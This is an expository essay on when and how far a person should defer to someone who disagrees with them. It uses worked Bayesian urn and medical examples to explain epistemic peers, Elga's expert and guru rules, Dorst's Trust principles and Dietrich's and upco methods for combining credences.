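# Deference between disagreeing people whose evidence differs

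## Two reasons why the other person might know better

Philosophers who study disagreement ask what someone should believe after learning that another, apparently competent person believes otherwise. A central idea is deference, which means letting another person's opinion settle yours, wholly or in part. How much deference makes sense depends on why the two people disagree. They may have seen different evidence, or they may have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence.

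Suppose Dr Cole and Dr Shah work on the same ward and are equally good at their job. Cole thinks their patient probably has pneumonia, while Shah thinks it is probably a clot in the lung. Shah has seen a scan that came back after Cole last opened the file. Cole should ask her what it showed. Neither need have made a mistake, and since they reason about equally well, Cole can expect to agree with her once he has seen the scan. If he can't get hold of it, he can still infer from her opinion roughly which diagnosis it supports, and he has good reason to rely on that.

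Now suppose there is no scan, and both doctors have read every page of the same file. Cole learns nothing by asking Shah what she saw, because he saw it too. He can still learn from her opinion that one of them may have made a mistake, and he has to work out who. He might go back over the reasoning with her, or consider which of them was more tired or has the better record with breathless patients.

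Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a fuller case of this kind. Two doctors in one practice examine the same patient, study the same records and read the relevant literature. Only two theories could explain the symptoms. Theory A is somewhat simpler, while Theory B fits the data a bit better. One doctor is 65% confident in A and 35% in B, and the other has the figures reversed. When they talk it through, they discover only that one cares more about simplicity and the other more about fit.

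Christensen gives an everyday example of each kind of case. In one, a friend thinks you had cereal this morning, but you remember having bacon and eggs, so you have evidence that your friend lacks. In the other, a friend thinks her child is the best violinist in the school. You have both heard him play many times, so she has plenty of evidence, but she judges it badly.

Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, divides the advantages one person can have over another into two classes, either of which can justify deference. One is greater familiarity with the evidence and arguments, as when the other person has everything you have and more. The other is superiority in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Kelly's example is someone who can't be objective about his own work and so has reason to trust a colleague's view of it. Elga (2007), in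 *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes the same distinction between deferring to a weather forecaster's information and deferring to her judgment.

### Credence, odds and an urn

To say how far somebody should change their opinion, philosophers measure opinions as credences. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.5 means the person thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

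Suppose an urn contains red and white balls. Either two-thirds or one-third of them are red, and at the start the two possibilities are equally likely. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back and shake the urn. Before the first draw, your credence that most of the balls are red is 0.5. This is your prior, the credence you have before taking a given body of evidence into account.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. If your credence is p, your odds are p divided by (1 − p), so a credence of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. You multiply your odds by it:

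new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A red ball comes up two-thirds of the time from a mostly red urn and one-third of the time from a mostly white one. Each red draw has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2 and doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red. Each white draw has a ratio of 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2 and halves those odds. A red and a white draw cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

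| Red draws minus white draws | Odds on "mostly red" | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

Both kinds of disagreement can arise over the urn. Suppose Cole privately draws three red balls and Shah privately draws two white ones. His credence is then 0.89 and hers is 0.20. Despite the wide gap, both have reasoned correctly. Now suppose instead that they watch the same four draws, three red and one white. The right credence is 0.80. If Shah announces 0.94, she has probably remembered the white ball as red, and they can find the mistake by going over the draws again.

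People seldom know the likelihood ratio of their evidence. A radiologist may know how often a certain shadow appears in patients with and without a clot, but nobody has figures for how much simplicity should count in favour of a diagnosis. Priors are also hard to separate from evidence. A doctor who trained where clots were common will start from a higher prior than one who did not, and her prior reflects old evidence that her colleague never had.

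### Who counts as a peer

Much of the literature concerns people who are equally well placed to judge a question. The term for such a person is "epistemic peer". Kelly takes it from the philosopher Gary Gutting, who in 1982 applied it to people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly adds evidence to the definition. In his sense, two people are epistemic peers on a question if and only if

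- they are equals in their familiarity with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and
- they are equals in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

He says the context determines how exact the equality has to be, much as it does when we call two people the same height.

Other writers use a looser definition and consider only how likely each person is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls someone a "likelihood peer" if they are as likely as you to answer the question correctly. If you think she has a 90% chance of getting it right and you have about 80%, she is your likelihood superior. Elga's version covers only cases where you disagree. You count a friend as a peer if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree, you are equally likely to be the one who is mistaken.

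Someone can be your likelihood peer without being your peer in Elga's sense. Suppose you think Taylor knows the scientific consensus on global warming about as well as you do, and that the two of you are therefore equally likely to judge correctly whether it is happening. That makes her your likelihood peer. But you are so confident it is happening that, if she denied it, you would think there was a 95% chance that she was the one in error, so she is not your peer in Elga's sense. Two students are peers in both senses if, when their answers to maths problems have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and neither the remaining 20%. Elga defends his usage by saying that it would be odd to call someone a peer, however clever and well informed, if you expected her to be the one at fault whenever you disagreed.

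The looser definition is enough for some purposes. A patient choosing between two doctors' opinions only needs to know which is more likely to be right. But the definition leaves out too much for the doctors themselves. In the urn example, if two people each draw their own ball and name the urn by its colour, each has a two-thirds chance of being right. If two people instead look at the same ball, each still has a two-thirds chance, so the looser definition counts both pairs as peers. But the people with separate balls will disagree in four cases out of nine (2 × 2/3 × 1/3) with nobody at fault, whereas the people who share a ball can disagree only if somebody has misread its colour or forgotten the rule. When they disagree, the first pair should compare what they drew, and the second pair should look at the ball again.

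In Christensen's more realistic example, two people poll different but comparable samples of the same population and get conflicting results. Their evidence is equally good, and the conflict may only mean that one sample was unrepresentative. Matheson, in *Disagreement*, allows for such pairs by requiring only that peers have "the same, or equally good, evidence". That is reasonable if the aim is to find people with equal chances of being right, but it groups the pollsters with two analysts who interpret the same poll differently.

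Better judgment and better evidence can also offset each other. A brilliant doctor who has read half the file and an average one who has read all of it might be right equally often. They would be peers on the looser definition but would meet neither of Kelly's conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the philosopher Bryan Frances's list of eight factors that can put one person in a better position than another to judge a question: cognitive ability, evidence brought to bear, background knowledge, time devoted to the question, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Evidence brought to bear belongs under evidence, and cognitive ability, biases and intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness belong under reasoning.

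The remaining four are harder to classify. Time, distraction and attention seem to affect how well somebody reasons, but Kelly counts the difference between careful study and a hasty reading as a difference in familiarity with the evidence. This is partly right, since a doctor who skipped page nine lacks the evidence on that page. A doctor who read page nine while distracted and drew the wrong conclusion seems instead to have reasoned badly from evidence she had. Background knowledge is ambiguous as well. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, imagines two people who read both the *National Enquirer* and the *New York Times*, one of whom believes the *Enquirer* to be the reliable paper. These readers have different evidence if background beliefs are evidence, but if such beliefs are part of how people judge evidence, the readers have the same evidence and one of them judges it worse. Trained skills,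 such as a radiologist's ability to read scans, raise a similar difficulty.

### How often people meet a peer

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between people who know each other to be peers in something close to Kelly's sense, because that case is harder. Hardly anyone denies that you should give weight to the opinion of someone with more evidence or better judgement than you. It is much less obvious what to do when neither person has the advantage, and the main dispute in the field is whether to give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own or to hold your ground.

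King argues that this situation is rare. Two people must really disagree rather than talk past each other, have the same evidence, be equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think they meet these conditions. He tests the evidence condition on Mike and Keith, two veteran metaphysicians who trained at similar schools, have published on the same problem, and have discussed it at conferences and by letter. Each still knows some arguments that the other does not. King thinks that to have really equal evidence, they would have to behave like another of his pairs, Peter and David, who read the same books, attend the same conferences and log their hours of study until the logs match, which few people do. Here King uses the narrowest account of evidence, which counts only arguments. If experiences and intuitions also count, equal evidence is rarer still, because describing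 an intuition to somebody does not give it to her.

Judging whether two people reason equally well is no simpler. One scientist may be better at logic and another at reading instruments, and these differences might or might not cancel out. The most direct way to find out is to compare their track records, which are often hard to obtain.

King makes exceptions for simple questions, such as the rules of tic-tac-toe, and for beginners, such as two students on their first day of organic chemistry, who have very little evidence to differ over. But he does not count cases, so the strength of his argument depends on how typical his examples are. They come largely from philosophy, where the relevant arguments are many and scattered. Two accountants reading the same balance sheet come much closer to having the same evidence than Mike and Keith do, even if each has also spent a career reading other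 balance sheets.

One may object that King's standard for being peers is too strict, since we call two people the same height without measuring them to the micron. King replies that the usual differences between people are large even by relaxed standards, and that peers in a relaxed sense don't always have to give up their beliefs when they disagree. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one clue, which only Holmes has and which establishes the defendant's guilt. They are peers by a relaxed standard, but Holmes can surely still believe the defendant is guilty when he hears that Mason disagrees.

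Suppose both detectives start at even odds and share nine items of evidence, each of which halves the odds on guilt. Mason's odds are then 1 to 512, a credence of about 0.002. If the clue, which only Holmes has, carries a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favour of guilt, his odds are about 20 to 1, a credence of 0.95. The detectives share nine of the ten items of evidence, but their credences are almost as far apart as possible. So anyone who holds that disagreement with a peer always requires suspending judgement has to keep the strict definition of a peer, and if King is right, few people meet it.

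Matheson accepts that peers are rare but thinks the idealized case of peer disagreement is worth studying because it gives a baseline. We move further than that towards the other person's view if we have reason to think her evidence or abilities are better than ours, and less far if we have reason to think they are worse.

That advice doesn't much help people who can't tell who is better placed, and King thinks people usually can't. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose equally able competitor disagrees with her about the weekend. The competitor may have information that she lacks, or the reverse. Feldman and Warfield leave open whether conclusions about strict peers apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia says they probably do, and compares the case to one about weight. Two strangers almost certainly don't weigh exactly the same, but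 if you have no idea which is heavier, you will decide as though they did.

The comparison is fair if the forecaster can only bet on who is right. Usually, though, she can also call her competitor and ask which readings the competitor used. If the competitor mentions one that the forecaster hasn't seen, the forecaster is in the same position as Cole before he saw the scan. If they used all the same readings, one of them has probably misjudged what those readings mean.

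## When to adopt the other person's opinion outright

Elga writes that he completely defers to his local forecaster about the weather. If her credence in rain is 0.6, so is his. He defers to her judgment and also to her information, because he thinks she knows everything relevant that he knows and more. He would have to stop copying her if she were too drunk to interpret her data, or if he knew something relevant that she didn't.

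Elga calls an adviser to whom you defer in both respects an expert. Let P stand for your credences and P′ for a set of credences that the adviser might turn out to have. You treat her as an expert if, for any claim H,

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

The bar means "given that". The left side is your credence in H supposing that she holds the opinions P′, and the right side is her credence in H.

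Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert deserves deference "simply because she possesses more information", and an analyst expert because she is "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another". Most doctors are both to their patients. An eyewitness is usually only a database expert, and a statistician to whom you hand your own figures is only an analyst expert. Deferring to an analyst who has the same evidence as you raises problems that deferring to a database expert does not, and in the simplest case one can prove that deferring to a database expert is right.

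### Someone who has seen everything you have

Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same prior and both reason correctly from what they see. Ana knows this, and knows that Ben has seen everything she has and perhaps more. If she learns that his credence in some claim is x, hers should become x.

Ana doesn't know what else Ben has seen, but she can list the possibilities and work out the credence each one supports. Because she and Ben share a prior and reason correctly, that is the credence Ben has if he saw that evidence, and the credence Ana would have if she saw it too. When Ben announces x, she can rule out every possibility that would have led him to a different credence. She may not know which of the remaining ones is true, but they all support x. Her new credence should be the average of the credences they support, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is, so it is also x.

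In symbols, let P be the shared prior, E Ana's evidence, and B the fact that Ben's credence in H is x. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the different bodies of total evidence that Ben might have and that support a credence of x. Each of them includes E, and given B exactly one of them is his. Then

P(H | E and B) = Σ P(Fᵢ | E and B) × P(H | Fᵢ) = Σ P(Fᵢ | E and B) × x = x

The first step holds because Fᵢ already contains E and determines Ben's credence. The last step holds because the weights add up to 1.

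An urn is equally likely to be two-thirds or one-third red. Ana has seen 2 red balls and 1 white one, so her credence that it is mostly red is 0.67. Ben saw those three draws and five more, for a total of 3 red and 5 white, so his credence is 0.20. Ana knows that Ben saw her draws, but not what else he saw, and he tells her only his credence. He might have seen three more balls, all white, or seven more, two of them red. Any draws that would give him a credence of 0.20 contain two more whites than reds in total, which makes the odds 1 to 4 that the urn is mostly red. So Ana should adopt his credence of 0.20.

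Adopting Ben's credence is fair to Ana's evidence, which was good and favoured the other answer, because his credence already takes her three draws into account. His five extra draws alone would have put him at odds of 1 to 8, a credence of 0.11, and her draws raised it to 0.20. If Ana moved only to the midpoint between their credences, 0.43, she would count her draws twice.

Splitting the difference would also lose Ana money. When her credence that the urn is mostly red is 0.67 and Ben's, after seeing her draws, is 0.20, the urn is mostly red one time in five. If she moved to 0.43, she would be willing to pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the urn is mostly red, and she would lose 20p a ticket on average.

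Ben, meanwhile, shouldn't move at all. He knows everything Ana knows, so her 0.67 is no news to him.

In the one case in five where the urn is mostly red, Ana's old opinion was closer to the truth than Ben's. She should still give it up, because nothing she knows would let her pick out those cases. If Carla has watched everything Ben has and more, Ana should adopt Carla's credence and can ignore Ben's. If Ben and Carla have each seen draws that the other missed, neither opinion is enough on its own.

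Outside urn examples, people can rarely list what an adviser might have seen. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, asks you to imagine opening a weather app and finding, to your surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. The standard account requires you to have already had a credence for every report the app might make, which is implausible if you had never thought about hurricanes in London. Roussos proposes the simpler procedure of taking the reported figure directly as a constraint on your new credence.

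Roussos also explains why adopting an expert's probability is often sensible when you have no idea what it is based on. A forecaster is calibrated if things she gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If you know she is calibrated, you can treat her forecasts as signals of the actual chances. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but we usually don't know which way they err, and Roussos expects us to do better by deferring to them than by keeping the opinions we had.

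A well-calibrated adviser may still lack some of your evidence. A forecaster who looked up how often it rains in June and gave that figure every day of the month would be calibrated over the years. But if you could see a storm coming in, it would be a mistake to adopt her forecast, because it doesn't take the storm into account.

### When you know something she doesn't

In Elga's example, he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this, and her credence in rain is 0.05. Elga should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding rather than 0.05, because she still knows far more than he does about the pressure and the wind. If she would then put rain at 0.6, his credence should be 0.6.

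He calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru. Where X is your extra information, the formula is

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

This formula uses her credence in H given X, whereas the expert formula uses her credence in H. If she already has all your evidence, X contains nothing new to her and the two formulas give the same result.

Suppose Ana saw one more red ball after Ben left the room. He still reports 0.20, which is odds of 1 to 4. A red ball would double his odds to 1 to 2, so Ana's credence should be 0.33. She doesn't need to know which balls Ben saw, because his opinion sums them up.

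Hall's distinction arose from a similar problem about objective chance. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that if you know the chance of some outcome, and nothing else that bears on it, your credence should equal that chance. This treats chance as a database expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains a problem with this proposal if chances depend on the whole pattern of events, past and future. A coin with a one-half chance of heads has a tiny chance of landing heads on all of its next million tosses. But if it did, the frequency of heads would be so high that the chance of heads would not have been one-half. So anyone who knows that the chance is one-half should be certain that the run won't happen, but Lewis's rule requires a tiny positive credence that it will.

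Hall responds by treating chance as an analyst expert. You set your credence in an outcome to its chance given your evidence, which here includes the fact that the chance of heads is one-half. Given that fact, the chance of the run is zero, which removes the contradiction.

Your own later opinions can need the same adjustment. The Reflection Principle says that you should treat your future self as an expert. This makes sense if tomorrow you will remember today's evidence and have some more, as Ben does with Ana's draws. But Joe, who had sushi this morning, will have forgotten it in a year, and he shouldn't start doubting now that he ate it. He should treat his future self as a guru, asking what that person would believe if he still had this morning's memories. Restoring lost evidence doesn't help when the future self's judgment will be impaired. Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk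 and sure he can drive perfectly well, and reminding him of a few facts then wouldn't make his opinion reliable.

To use the guru formula, you have to know how the adviser would respond to your evidence. A patient who remembers an odd taste in his mouth the day before may have no idea whether his doctor would think it important. If he guesses badly, he could end up with a worse opinion than if he had accepted her diagnosis. He should tell her about the taste and see whether she changes her mind. If he would rather not admit something, he can ask how likely the diagnosis would be for a patient who had done it. Roussos designed his procedure to handle conditional answers like this as well as plain forecasts.

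### Deferring to a worse reasoner

The proof requires only that Ben respond correctly to his evidence. He can be less clever than Ana, as long as he can handle the question.

Suppose a seven-year-old sees a van hit a cyclist at a junction. The police officer who arrives later is much better at weighing evidence, but he didn't see it happen. If she had a clear view and says the light was red for the van, he should believe her. He knows some things she doesn't, such as that the driver has a clean record, but the record only helps someone who has to guess the colour of the light. Hearing about it would give a child who saw the light plainly no reason to change her mind, so the officer's extra information makes no difference in the guru formula. Christensen's friend should take your word about your breakfast for the same reason, whichever of you is the better reasoner.

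The officer should be more careful if the child might have misremembered. Suppose children of her age, with that view, name the colour correctly 19 times in 20, and the driver's record and the other evidence had given the officer a credence of only 0.1 that the light was red. Her statement that it was red multiplies the officer's odds by 19, from 1:9 to 19:9, which is a credence of 0.68. This is a large increase, but the driver's record now affects the officer's credence because it bears on whether the child made a mistake.

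The officer should also distinguish what the witness saw from what she concludes. She may believe that the driver had time to stop. She has better evidence on this than he does, but judging it takes some knowledge of speeds and braking distances. He should ask her where the van was when the cyclist pulled out, accept her answer, and decide for himself whether the driver had time to stop.

### Forecasts too absurd to follow

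Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer to someone no matter what they say. He would share his forecaster's confidence that it will snow tomorrow, but if she were confident that it will rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone crazy. He would also give little weight to learning that he himself would come to believe it. He adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain of your ability to recognise one.

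This is consistent with the proof, which applies only if you know that the other person has your evidence and reasons well from it. A strange enough opinion gives you grounds to doubt that. Suppose that on any given day one forecaster in a thousand is having a breakdown or playing a prank, and that one in ten thousand of those would forecast eggplants. Suppose a sound forecaster would do so one day in a billion, since only extraordinary evidence could persuade her. Then an eggplant forecast is about a hundred times as likely to come from an unsound forecaster as from a sound one. A forecast of snow gives you no reason to doubt the forecaster, because unsound forecasters are no more likely than sound ones to predict it.

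By that test Ana has no reason to doubt Ben. If she had known before he spoke that he had seen five more draws, she would have thought there was a 14% chance that they would bring him to exactly 0.20. His answer of 0.20 is surprising, but an honest and accurate Ben might well give it.

### Advisers who are unsure of their own judgment

Ben knows exactly what he has seen and what it supports, but a good doctor reading a blurred scan may rationally be unsure whether she has judged it correctly. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call experts modest if they are not certain that their own opinions deserve deference. Elga's expert formula leads to contradictions when applied to modest experts.

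Dorst gives an example in *Evidence*. Either you or Imani is the better judge of some evidence you share. Imani is certain that she is, and you think it's 50-50. You then learn that the better judge, whoever that is, has a credence of exactly 0.5 that Imani is the better judge. If you treat the better judge as an expert, you should adopt 0.5. But Imani's credence is 1, so the better judge must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should drop to 0.

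The trouble is that you have learned something the expert didn't know, which is that hers is the expert opinion. As with the clouds, you could try adopting the opinion she would have if she knew this too. Dorst and colleagues show that this amended formula is too permissive. Suppose you think two possibilities, A and B, are equally likely. If A is true, the expert's credence in B is 0.8, and if B is true, her credence in A is 0.8, so she always favours the wrong one. Nobody would say that you defer to her, but you still satisfy the amended formula, because anyone who learned which opinion was the expert one, including her, could work out whether A or B was true.

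By their own standard, you defer to someone if, for every decision, you would rather let her make it for you using her credences than make it yourself using yours. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. The person who always favours the wrong possibility fails the test, since she would lose every bet she placed for you. A modest expert can pass it. If her credence is 0.9 in A when A is true, and 0.8 in B when B is true, you would do better to let her bet for you than to bet on your own view that the two are equally likely.

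Dorst had earlier proposed a rule for credences, which he calls Trust. In its simplest form it is

P(H | her credence in H is at least t) ≥ t

If you learn that she is at least 70% confident, you should be at least 70% confident too. This rule avoids the contradiction in Imani's case. If you learn that the better judge is at least 0.5 confident in Imani, it could still be either of you, so your credence can stay at 0.5. If you learn that the better judge is at least 0.7 confident, it must be Imani, and your credence goes to 1. The contradiction arose only from learning that the figure was exactly 0.5, which ruled Imani out. Dorst argues that if an expert's credences tend to be higher in true claims, learning that her credence in a claim is above some level can never count against the claim, but learning its exact value sometimes can.

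He extended the rule to her credences given some further fact, and conjectured that this full version was equivalent to the standard about decisions. He and his co-authors later found a counterexample with only three possibilities. They proved that a stronger rule, Total Trust, is equivalent to the standard. Total Trust also covers estimates of quantities, such as a patient's temperature or the payoff of a bet. Under this rule, if all you know is that her estimate is at least t, yours should be at least t.

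This changes nothing for Ana and Ben, because the decision standard and the expert formula agree whenever the expert is sure of her own opinions. If an adviser is less sure of her own opinions, you can't always adopt her exact credence. But if a treatment is worth having when the credence in a clot is above 0.3, and all you learn is that her credence is above 0.3, yours should be too.

People also usually defer to someone on only some questions. Dorst and colleagues mention a forecaster whose view you would accept about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. When you defer on only one question, the decision standard and the expert formula are not always equivalent, even if she has no doubts about herself.

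### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when you accept an expert's opinion, you should stop relying on the reasons you had before. She writes that the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (quoted in a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). She modelled this on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She also holds that the reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had just as much reason to believe that.

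Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, explains the usual argument for adopting an expert's opinion outright. Laypeople are much less reliable than experts at assessing the evidence. An ideal thinker could perhaps give the expert's opinion a great deal of weight and her own assessment a little, but real people overrate their own judgment, so they may do better to ignore it. Jennifer Lackey objects that an expert might say something obviously absurd. If you may reject her testimony then, your own reasons must still count for something. Worsnip finds this objection stronger against deferring to one expert than against deferring to a broad consensus. He adds that people who can't assess the evidence at all, such as someone without training looking at raw climate data, may be right not to try.

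Ana reaches the same credence whether she replaces her reasons with Ben's opinion or adds his opinion to them. If she replaces them, she adopts his credence of 0.20. If she adds his opinion, she has to count only what she learns from it beyond what she already knew, which is that he has since seen three more whites than reds. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/8, so her odds go from 2 to 1 down to 1 to 4, and her credence is again 0.20.

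The two approaches differ only if she multiplies Ben's odds by the likelihood ratio of everything she has seen, which counts her draws twice. The table compares this mistake to replacing her odds with Ben's and to counting every draw once, both when Ben has seen all her draws and when she has also seen a red ball that he hasn't.

| How Ana combines her evidence with Ben's 0.20 | Ben has seen all her draws | She has seen one extra red ball |
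|---|---|---|
| Takes Ben's credence and drops her own reasons | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multiplies Ben's odds by the ratio for all her draws | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Counts every draw once | 0.20 | 0.33 |

In the second case, both simple policies go wrong. Ana has to drop the three draws Ben has already taken into account and keep the one he hasn't.

Even in the first case, Ana can use her draws to check on Ben. Suppose he had said that he saw only one ball more than she did, and reported 0.20. One more ball could only have moved him from 0.67 to 0.80 or 0.50, so she would know that something was wrong. Lackey's objection requires that your own reasons have a use when the expert's opinion makes no sense, and here they do. Zagzebski can allow this too, since Ana is using her draws to decide whether Ben is an authority at all. Once she has decided that he is, her draws don't change her opinion any further.

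The dispute matters more if Ana is unsure about Ben. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he lost count, which would make his figure worthless and mean she should stay at 0.67. Her credence should then be 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.67, or about 0.25, so her own opinion moves her by only 0.05. If she tends to overrate her own memory and underrate Ben's, she may well do better to adopt 0.20.

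## Combining opinions when each person has evidence the other lacks

Ana could adopt Ben's credence outright because he had seen all her draws. More often, each person has evidence the other lacks. Suppose Ana and Ben now each draw from the urn without seeing the other's draws. The urn is still equally likely to be two-thirds or one-third red. Ana draws two more reds than whites, so her credence that it is mostly red is 0.80. Ben draws one more white than red, so his is 0.33.

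Each can treat the other as a guru, adopting the credence the other would have with both people's evidence. Ana asks what Ben would think if he had also seen her draws. His odds are 1 to 2 and her draws have a likelihood ratio of 4, so his odds would become 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. Ben asks what Ana would think if she had also seen his draws. Her odds are 4 to 1 and his draws would halve them, which also gives 2 to 1. If each adopted the other's current credence instead, they would swap opinions and be no better off.

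Two people who share a prior and reason correctly will always reach the same credence once each learns the other's evidence. Let P be the prior, X Ana's evidence and Y Ben's. Ben's credence in a claim H is P(H | Y), and it would become P(H | X and Y) if he learned X. Ana's credence is P(H | X), and it would also become P(H | X and Y) if she learned Y. Someone who had watched every draw would have this same credence. So two people can each defer to the other without contradiction.

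The midpoint between Ana's and Ben's credences that the urn is mostly red is 0.57, which is too low. Ana's draws favour a mostly red urn by a factor of 4, while Ben's count against it by a factor of only 2. Their combined draws contain one more red than white, so the probability that the urn is mostly red is two in three.

### Working from the credences alone

Ana doesn't need to know which balls Ben drew, or how many. If she knows that he started at even odds and is now at 1 to 2, she can work out that his evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Anyone's likelihood ratio is their present odds divided by their prior odds. Let O be the prior odds that Ana and Ben share, and let A and B be their present odds. Someone who had both people's evidence would have odds of

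O × (A/O) × (B/O) = A × B / O

The two people should multiply their odds together and divide by the prior odds, because each person's odds include the prior, which should count only once.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the two people's evidence is independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. Ana's and Ben's draws meet this condition, because they are related only through the contents of the urn. If Ana draws a red ball, the urn is more likely to be mostly red, so the probability that Ben's first ball is red rises from 1/2 to 5/9. But his chance of drawing red is 2/3 if the urn is mostly red and 1/3 if it is mostly white, whatever she draws.

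Now suppose that Ana and Ben each draw one red ball. Both have a credence of 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 4 to 1, a credence of 0.80. They already agreed, but both should become more confident, because two red balls have come up and each knew about only one.

The prior can make a large difference. Suppose one in ten patients with certain symptoms has a clot, so Dr Cole and Dr Shah both start at 0.1. Cole sees a blood test, Shah sees a scan, and each reaches 0.5. Each has seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 9, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, though a credence of 0.5 may make it look as if neither has learned much. Together their odds should be (1 × 1) ÷ (1/9), which is 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9.

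Dietrich's *Bayesian Group Belief* (2010) tabulates the result for other priors. Two people now at 0.5 have a combined credence of 0.75 if they started at 0.25, 0.5 if they started at 0.5, and 0.1 if they started at 0.9. A higher prior leads to a lower combined credence because the table holds their present opinions fixed. If Cole and Shah had started at 0.9 and fallen to 0.5, each would have seen strong evidence against a clot.

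Dietrich proves a general theorem for any number of people and any number of rival hypotheses. The group's credence in each hypothesis should be proportional to

group's prior × (first person's credence ÷ first person's prior) × … × (last person's credence ÷ last person's prior)

and the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The theorem assumes that everyone responds correctly to their own evidence, that the evidence is independent given each hypothesis, and that the group accepts each person's view of how probable their own evidence was under each hypothesis. Dietrich defends the last assumption with the example of a juror who notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face. The other jurors may have no opinion about how likely a guilty person would be to smile like that, and she may not be able to describe it to them. She only has to report her credences from before and after she saw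 it.

The theorem also covers people with different priors, who may still disagree after taking account of each other's evidence. Suppose Cole trained where clots were common and started at 0.5, while Shah started at 0.2. Cole is now at 0.80 and Shah at 0.50. Each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, for a combined ratio of 16. Applying that ratio to their own priors, Cole should end up at odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94, and Shah at 4 to 1, or 0.80.

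If the two doctors need a single figure, they have to agree on a prior. Dietrich suggests, among other options, averaging their priors. He thinks this is easier to justify than averaging their current opinions, because the priors rest on the same information. If they take the geometric mean of their prior odds (the square root of the product), they start at 1 to 2 and end at 8 to 1, a credence of 0.89.

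### Evidence that both people have seen

Suppose Ana and Ben watch one red draw together, and then each privately draws another red. Each has now seen two red balls and has a credence of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94, but this counts the shared draw twice. The correct odds from the three draws are 8 to 1, a credence of 0.89.

They can correct this by treating the shared ball as part of the prior. After that draw, their odds were 2 to 1, so their combined odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8, or 8 to 1. In the formula, O should be the odds supported by all the information the two people share.

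Ana's earlier deference to Ben is a special case of this rule. He had seen all her draws, so their shared evidence was the same as her evidence and supported her odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying her odds by his odds of 1 to 4, then dividing by the shared odds of 2 to 1, gives 1 to 4, which is his credence of 0.20.

With three or more people, some evidence may be known to two of them but not to everyone. Dietrich's example is a jury in which one juror has heard the first witness, another has heard the second, and a third has heard both. Suppose Ana and Carla watch one red draw, Ben and Carla watch another, and then each of the three privately draws a red ball. Ana and Ben each have odds of 4 to 1, and Carla has odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 128 to 1, a credence of 0.99. But only five red balls were drawn, so the right odds are 32 to 1, a credence of 0.97.

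They can't correct this by dividing by a prior that all three share, because there is no ball that all three saw. Dietrich combines the opinions in steps. Ana and Ben have no draws in common, so their opinions combine to 16 to 1. Carla saw two red balls that Ana or Ben also saw. Those two balls support odds of 4 to 1, so the final odds are 16 × 8 ÷ 4 = 32 to 1.

For this to work, each subgroup that has evidence in common must work out what that evidence alone supports. If every possible subgroup had such evidence, a group of ten people would need to supply 1,023 opinions. It is often easier to tell everyone about the partly shared evidence before combining opinions.

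### Upco and synergy

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simpler rule that leaves out the prior. They call it upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If your credence is p and the other person's is q, you should both move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the same as multiplying your odds by theirs, so it agrees with the earlier formula when the shared prior is 0.5.

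Easwaran and colleagues offer upco as a shortcut for updating on another person's credence. Ideally, you would treat her credence like any other evidence, but that requires a prior opinion about how likely she was to report each possible credence if the claim were true and if it were false. If two people each have opinions about two claims, in steps of a tenth, there are more than 300,000 combinations to consider. Upco gives the same answer as the full calculation if you think her chance of reporting q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. A report of 0.8 is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies your odds by 4.

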